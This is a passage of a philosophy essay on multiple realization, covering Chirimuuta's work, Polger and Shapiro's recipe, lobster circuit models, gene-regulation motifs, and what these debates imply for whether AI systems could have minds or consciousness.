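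The circuits must also belong to different physical kinds. It is doubtful that they do, because many of them differ only in degree. But among the successful circuits, six of the seven connections took every strength from zero, meaning no connection, to the maximum. A circuit that lacks a connection has a different wiring diagram from one where that connection is strong, so there is a fair case for calling them different kinds.

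The third condition, that the differences contribute to the shared function, is easier to meet because the values in a working circuit compensate for one another. Aizawa argues that such "compensatory differences" can realize exactly the same specific property, not just a roughly similar one.

The verdict on the lobsters then depends on how one reads the fourth condition. If it discounts any variation normal within a species, as Polger and Shapiro's answer about cone cells suggests, the lobsters fail it. According to the encyclopedia, however, the 2012 version of the condition discounts physical variation that merely corresponds to individual differences in the function itself.

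The model allows a test of this second reading. The team picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each they collected all the circuits within 10% of it on every one of the fifteen measures. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits. The groups had different pacemaker neurons, so differences between pacemakers largely show up as differences in speed and should not count. Within each group, though, most connection strengths varied over the whole range. These differences don't correspond to differences in the rhythm, so they count. The recipe therefore accommodates robustness better than Chirimuuta feared, if Polger and Shapiro are willing to apply it this way.

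The case fits MR2.0 more easily. The team fixed the function first and looked for mechanisms that could perform it, which is reverse engineering. They also reasoned that an animal needs appropriate behaviour more than any particular conductance, which resembles an ultimate explanation. Robustness is a little harder to show, because a collection of working settings doesn't reveal what happens when one circuit's components change. The later *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examined this using 100 different models with similar outputs, and its title gives the result. But MR2.0 has no conditions of its own, so it offers no clear reason to exclude the pacemaker differences, which the recipe handles well.

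Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how natural circuits are built. Their doubt resembles Polger and Shapiro's point about modelling, since the database shows which settings could work, not which ones lobsters have. Channel densities vary in real neurons, but the measurements don't show that lobsters use the whole range found in the model.

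### Defender or doubter?

In *Multiple Realization in Systems Biology*, Fang cites Chirimuuta's 2018 paper as a defence of the view that multiple realization is common in biology. Fang's own evidence comes from network motifs, small patterns of gene regulation that recur in organisms from bacteria to humans much more often than expected by chance.

Two of these motifs let a cell raise the level of a protein quickly. In negative autoregulation, a gene starts producing its protein at a high rate, and the protein then represses the gene, so production slows as the level approaches its target. In the other motif, a kind of feed-forward loop, one protein switches on both the target gene and a second protein that represses the target. The repressor takes time to build up, so production starts fast and then slows. With either motif, the protein reaches half its final level sooner than it would under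 simple regulation.

Fang argues that the pair meets all four conditions of the Official Recipe. The first condition was the hardest to document, because systems biologists have no official category for "motifs that speed up the response". Fang infers one from their practice, noting that the biologist Uri Alon groups such motifs as different ways of doing the same thing. This supports both Booth's point about missing classifications and Chirimuuta's advice to look at how scientists work.

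A second pair of motifs keeps the pattern of tissues in a developing fruit fly stable when the level of a signalling molecule fluctuates. In both, the molecule speeds up its own breakdown. In one motif it does this by boosting a receptor that helps break it down, and in the other by suppressing a receptor that protects it.

These are good cases, and they count against Polger and Shapiro's statement in "Responses to Critics" that multiple realization is "more like an exception than a rule". Fang concludes that it may not be the rule in biology but is certainly not an exception. Two pairs of motifs are a small sample for that conclusion, even if the motifs occur in many species, and none of their functions is psychological. The cases also give Chirimuuta only partial support. If ordinary biological examples satisfy the recipe, Polger and Shapiro may have defined multiple realization correctly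 and misjudged only how common it is, so there is less need for a new definition.

Fang pairs Chirimuuta with Rami Koskinen, who writes about synthetic biology. In that field, engineers choose a biological function and try to perform it with parts or materials that evolution never used, such as genetic molecules other than DNA and RNA. Fixing the function in advance makes it easier to tell whether two designs share it. Success would be strong evidence that the function is multiply realizable, but would not show how often nature has realized functions in more than one way.

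Polger's entry on multiple realizability in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead lists Chirimuuta's 2014 paper on canonical neural computations among those that question how widespread the phenomenon is. In that paper, she discusses models that ignore the biophysical details of neurons to describe what information they process. These models explain why neurons should behave as they do, for example because their responses reduce redundancy, without breaking the mechanism down into parts. Polger and Shapiro take this to mean that computational explanations redescribe what the brain achieves and need not imply that the brain is literally a computer. If so, the success of these explanations is poor evidence that the brain runs multiply realizable computations.

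This undermines one argument for multiple realization, but it is not a denial that multiple realization is common. Chirimuuta writes in the abstract of the 2014 paper that canonical neural computations can have numerous biophysical realizations. Fang's reading goes too far in the other direction. Fang credits her with showing how central and prevalent functional thinking is in biology, but that does not show how often functions are multiply realized.

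The two readings therefore conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different papers. One can also doubt the old argument from computation and still think that living systems often keep a function going by different means. On this evidence, neither paper contains an estimate of how common multiple realization is.

The 2018 paper has had a modest reception. PhilArchive listed five citations of it on 17 November 2025, though it counts only citations recorded in its own database.

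## What the argument implies for comparing brains with AI

Published accounts of Chirimuuta's 2018 paper describe no argument about AI. The implications for comparing brains with AI come from her later work and from what readers can infer from the idea of function she defended.

Suppose that the function of a brain process is what it does for a living animal. A phone that finds edges in photographs may compute the same mapping that Marr attributed to the early visual system. But a cat needs to find edges to catch prey and land on walls, while the phone is not alive and only its owner benefits. So computing the same mapping is not enough to give the phone's process the function it has in the cat.

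This inference removes one reason for crediting a machine with the functions of a brain. It leaves open whether a machine could have them, since a machine might have needs of its own. The inference also requires more than MR2.0 provides, because the phone and the cat do share a function by Marr's standard of fit between computation and task. Excluding the phone requires adding that the task must matter to the system that performs it.

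### Like a computer

Chirimuuta changed her mind about computational models of the brain during a sabbatical in 2018. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she calls this a "substantial turnaround" and credits it to her reading in early twentieth-century philosophy of science and neurology. "Marr, Mayr, and MR" also came out in 2018, so it probably reflects her earlier thinking.

When a computational model predicts brain data well, most neuroscientists and philosophers of cognitive science conclude that the brain performs that computation. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Chirimuuta calls this the literal interpretation. It implies multiple realizability, because a computation such as multiplying 653 by 10 can run on neurons, gears or transistors.

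Chirimuuta set out her alternative in a 2021 chapter. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, a post about that chapter, she discusses the philosopher Kevin Lande, who thinks that either brains really are computers or people who call them computers are speaking metaphorically and saying something untrue. She instead treats the comparison as a scientific analogy, which helps researchers think about something strange through something familiar. For example, physicists find it useful to model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, though nobody thinks it is one.

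Chirimuuta's main example is Marr's account of edge detection. Marr and his colleague Shimon Ullman compared their model's output with recordings from cells in the cat's visual system, and found similar peaks as edges came and went. But the cells respond more to a light edge on a grey background than to a dark one, while the model responds equally to both. Marr left this difference out of the model, and Chirimuuta thinks another scientist would have been equally justified in including it. She concludes that the pattern shared by the model and the cells depends partly on what researchers choose to average, keep and ignore.

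A defender of the literal interpretation could answer that Marr's function was slightly wrong and that a better model would correct it. That seems fair in this case. But Chirimuuta argues more generally that recordings from anything as complicated as a brain fit several mathematical descriptions, so we can't tell from the data alone which one the brain "really" computes. A related puzzle about implementation is that one can map countless computations onto any complex physical system, so a literalist needs a theory of which ones the system actually implements. The existing theories are all controversial, and someone who treats the computer as an analogy doesn't need one.

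The nucleus example helps Chirimuuta less than it first appears. The liquid-drop model works because nuclei and drops share some properties, such as a surface that takes energy to enlarge. A successful analogy is therefore evidence of some shared structure, even if the two things differ in nature. That may be all a functionalist needs, provided the shared structure is what matters for having a mind.

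### Levels that come from machines

In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta extends the argument to Marr's three levels. Marr explained all three with machines before he turned to the brain, without commenting on the change of subject. She cites Daniel Dennett's observation that the levels match the order in which engineers work, first deciding what a device should do, then planning in the abstract how it could do it, and then building it. Users of the resulting device can ignore most of what happens inside it. Someone who writes a program in Python needn't know the machine code it becomes or the voltages in the chip.

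In 1962, Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect organisms to be like this too. A watchmaker who builds stable sub-assemblies first is much more likely to finish a watch. Simon argued that evolution could likewise produce complex organisms only by first producing stable simpler forms, which then became parts of larger ones. If he was right, the parts of an organism interact only weakly, and scientists can study each separately and at its own level.

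Chirimuuta replies that evolution often puts an old trait to a new use, so that one part has several jobs and influences run between levels in all directions. She also borrows an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. A radio's tuner has a narrowly specified job, but an arbitrary cluster of the radio's resistors and transistors does not. Nobody can assume in advance that a group of neurons is like the tuner.

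This is a good argument against taking levels for granted, but it doesn't show that they are absent everywhere. The lobster's rhythm-making network has a clear output, and researchers have learned a lot by treating it as a unit. In her book, Chirimuuta grants that brains must tolerate some variation in their fine detail and must be modular to some extent, but denies that they must therefore have the architecture of a computer.

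Chirimuuta's later work differs most sharply from the 2018 paper on reverse engineering, which was then one of the three sources of MR2.0. By 2022 she describes it as treating an organ as if it were an artefact, so that it makes sense to people who design things. She still considers the method useful. A single neuron offers thousands of molecular targets for an experiment, and in *The Brain Abstracted* she argues that neuroscientists who assumed nothing about its function would hardly know where to begin. But she no longer infers from the method's success that the brain has the computational function they attribute to it independently of the scientists who study it.

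MR2.0 faces some difficulty without that inference. If researchers partly construct a function, then two systems that share it may have in common something the researchers brought to both. One could keep MR2.0 as an account of how life scientists classify things, but it would then have little bearing on whether a machine could have a mind. Chirimuuta now mentions multiple realization mostly as a difficulty for the literal interpretation. She cites Polger and Shapiro's evidence against multiple realization as a reason to find a view that doesn't need it, though she allows that the evidence is disputed.

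### Does the material matter?

In 2022 she also published a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, which PhilPeople lists under the title "The Case for Medium Dependence". The dispute is over whether thinking is medium-independent, like addition, or depends on its material, like digestion. A process is medium-independent if one can specify it fully without mentioning any particular material. Digestion does not qualify because it has to break down food, and a device that reproduced the pattern of chemical changes in some other material would not digest anything.

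Chirimuuta's other work from the period gives reasons for putting it closer to digestion. Engineers keep the parts of a computer that process information separate from those that hold it together, but brains have no such clean division. For instance, neuroscientists long thought that glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, merely supported them, but Chirimuuta notes that this no longer appears to be so. She draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the signalling that cells use to maintain themselves also matters to cognition. On his view, a computer could match a brain's functions only coarsely.

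In 2022 work challenging multiple realizability, the philosopher Rosa Cao reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. She argues that function itself restricts what can realize a mind, because the more fully one describes what a neuron does, the fewer materials can do it. For example, neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and so can affect neighbouring cells without a synapse. An artificial neuron that copied only electrical pulses would leave this out, and one that also released the gas, responded to it and let it through would have to be quite like a cell.

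A functionalist can accept this argument without sharing Chirimuuta's doubts about levels or literal computation, and conclude that fewer things can have minds than Putnam supposed. But the argument assumes that the gas itself belongs in the description. If the gas only makes nearby neurons more or less active, a simulation could store its concentration at each point as a number and adjust the neurons to match.

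### Deep networks

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) think artificial neural networks may make multiple realization a fact rather than a speculation. They point out that such networks predict human neural responses well in several domains. Researchers have also recovered the tree structures of grammar from the internal states of language models, and these structures seem to help cause the models' grammatical behaviour.

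McGrath and Russin's main argument concerns what would follow if the mind were multiply realizable. They accept Fodor's conclusion that mental kinds would not be identical to brain kinds, but they deny that psychologists could therefore ignore the brain. People can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn is not any particular kind of object. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing from the look of the pieces, but someone who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row are alike. Psychologists are still working out the rules, so they can find clues in both brains and artificial networks. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks might be mere implementations of the symbolic systems that psychologists already studied. McGrath and Russin answer that an implementation can still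 be informative.

Chirimuuta would agree that one shouldn't ignore the biology. But people made up the rules of chess, and an observer can get them right or wrong. She doubts that the brain contains a comparable set of rules for an observer to recover. The evidence from grammar is better than a resemblance between curves, because it concerns what a network's internal states do. But grammar is a favourable case, since whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't depend on who or what produces it. Hunger and pain, Putnam's examples, are much more closely tied to a body.

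Josh Bongard and Michael Levin had argued that modern machines lack the rigid, modular structure that made older ones misleading as models of organisms. Chirimuuta replies that deep networks, though closer to organisms in this respect, are hard to understand, whereas scientists compared brains with machines because they understood the machines. Chirimuuta also warns that this opacity may hide other differences between a trained network and an organism.

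Chirimuuta's other reservation is about learning. The networks she describes learn during training and then keep their connections fixed. Training one on new material may overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic interference. Animals learn while they act, using cells that constantly rebuild themselves. She acknowledges that engineers are working on this. The contrast is already less sharp than it was for the image classifiers she mostly discusses, since a language model can pick up a new pattern within a conversation while its connections stay the same. Her more basic claim is that an animal's learning depends on its needs and its course of life, and better performance by machines would not refute that.

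She also resists the view, which Cao defended with Daniel Yamins in 2021, that artificial and biological networks reach interchangeable solutions to the same difficult tasks. That view is compatible with Cao's view about nitric oxide. A hard task may leave so few workable solutions that a brain and an artificial network arrive at the same one, even if the artificial units could not do everything that a neuron does.

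### The critics of *The Brain Abstracted*

Haueis, in the 2026 *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, reports that the book defends biologism, the claim that only biological systems have minds. This claim is much stronger than the analogical interpretation, on which one merely does not infer from successful models that the brain is a computer. Someone who is cautious about what the models show can still think that some machine might have a mind.

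Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two arguments for biologism and ask which Chirimuuta accepts. The "too messy" argument is that minds depend on biological processes so entangled that no digital system could emulate them. The "too neat" argument is that brains are special because they use energy far more efficiently than the best computers. The first is the better argument for biologism, because efficiency might explain why evolution produced the brains it did, but an inefficient mind would still be a mind. The "too messy" argument also has a weakness, since a process can be too complicated to copy in practice without being essential to thought.

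Danielle Williams defends the claim that part of cognition is computation. According to Haueis, she argues that cognitive systems could compute even if the brain doesn't literally implement the descriptions in scientists' models. She adds that one can accept multiple realizability and still deny that AI realizes cognition in a strong sense. If she is right, whether the models are literally true of the brain is largely independent of whether AI realizes cognition. Zoe Drayson objects to Chirimuuta's scepticism about the models themselves. How scientists came by a theory doesn't settle whether it is true, even though they may learn about the brain by manipulating it in ways shaped by their practical interests.

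Earlier commentators had also asked how much follows from the need to simplify. Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that simple models are often preferable to detailed ones. Figdor asks, in the title of her commentary, *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* A model that omits most of the brain might still explain what it was built to explain.

Chirimuuta responded to the symposium in the same journal. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, her replies cover the epistemology of science, metaphysical concerns, and the relations between science, technology and philosophy. Another paper of hers from 2026 is about structural representation, the idea that a mind represents the world by containing relations that mirror relations among things outside it, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. She considers this idea crucial to the claim that an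 AI could represent the world as a human does. This makes sense, since ink and silicon can preserve the same relations.

Her paper traces the idea to structuralist movements in late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century science, mathematics and philosophy. This history can show that the idea was one choice among others, but not that it is false. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon set her paper among others that address the question directly. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that the internal representations of language models have content of their own, without bodily contact with the world. Colin Klein accepts that these models can represent complex structures, but thinks they do so in a format that is remarkably simple compared with ours.

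### Which description matters

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, offer a way to state the disagreement precisely for consciousness, though not for mental states in general. They extend Marr's three levels to five: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. They relate the levels by coarse-graining, or discarding detail. If *f* assigns a coarse state to each detailed state, two different detailed states *x* and *y* can have *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*). Both then realize the same coarse state, so that state is multiply realizable.

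This does not settle the older debate, because steel and aluminium corkscrews also share a coarse description, yet they fail the Official Recipe for multiple realization. Silicon may also be unable to satisfy a given coarse description, and the description may leave out something relevant to a mind. Chandaria and colleagues leave that last possibility open by asking which level is the critical one. They treat theories that require a particular material as limits on what can realize a level. Their credence that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on their assumptions, and the choice of critical level affects the result as much as the interpretation of the evidence does.

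The comparison between brains and AI depends on whether one can specify the functions that matter for mind without mentioning a living body and its history. The history may be the lesser obstacle for AI. If functions are effects that selection has favoured, a trained network has something similar, because training keeps the settings that reduce error. The body is harder to replace, and experiments could help show whether its details matter. Neuroscientists often summarize the input to a neuron as excitation minus inhibition. According to Chirimuuta, the chemical details affect neurons in ways that this summary doesn't capture. If such details also change what an animal perceives or decides while the summary stays the same, models that rely on the summary leave out something that matters to cognition.

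A functionalist can respond by adding a variable to the model, such as the concentration of nitric oxide. If a few additions recovered the lost behaviour, that would support medium independence. The results would instead support Chirimuuta's argument if there were always more variables to add, or if the added variables made sense only as part of how a cell keeps itself alive.

The lobster circuit partly supports both sides. Prinz's simulated neurons produced the right rhythm without living tissue, but they didn't move any food. If someone connected such a simulation to a real gut and it drove the muscles properly, that would show that the function needs a body but not living neurons.
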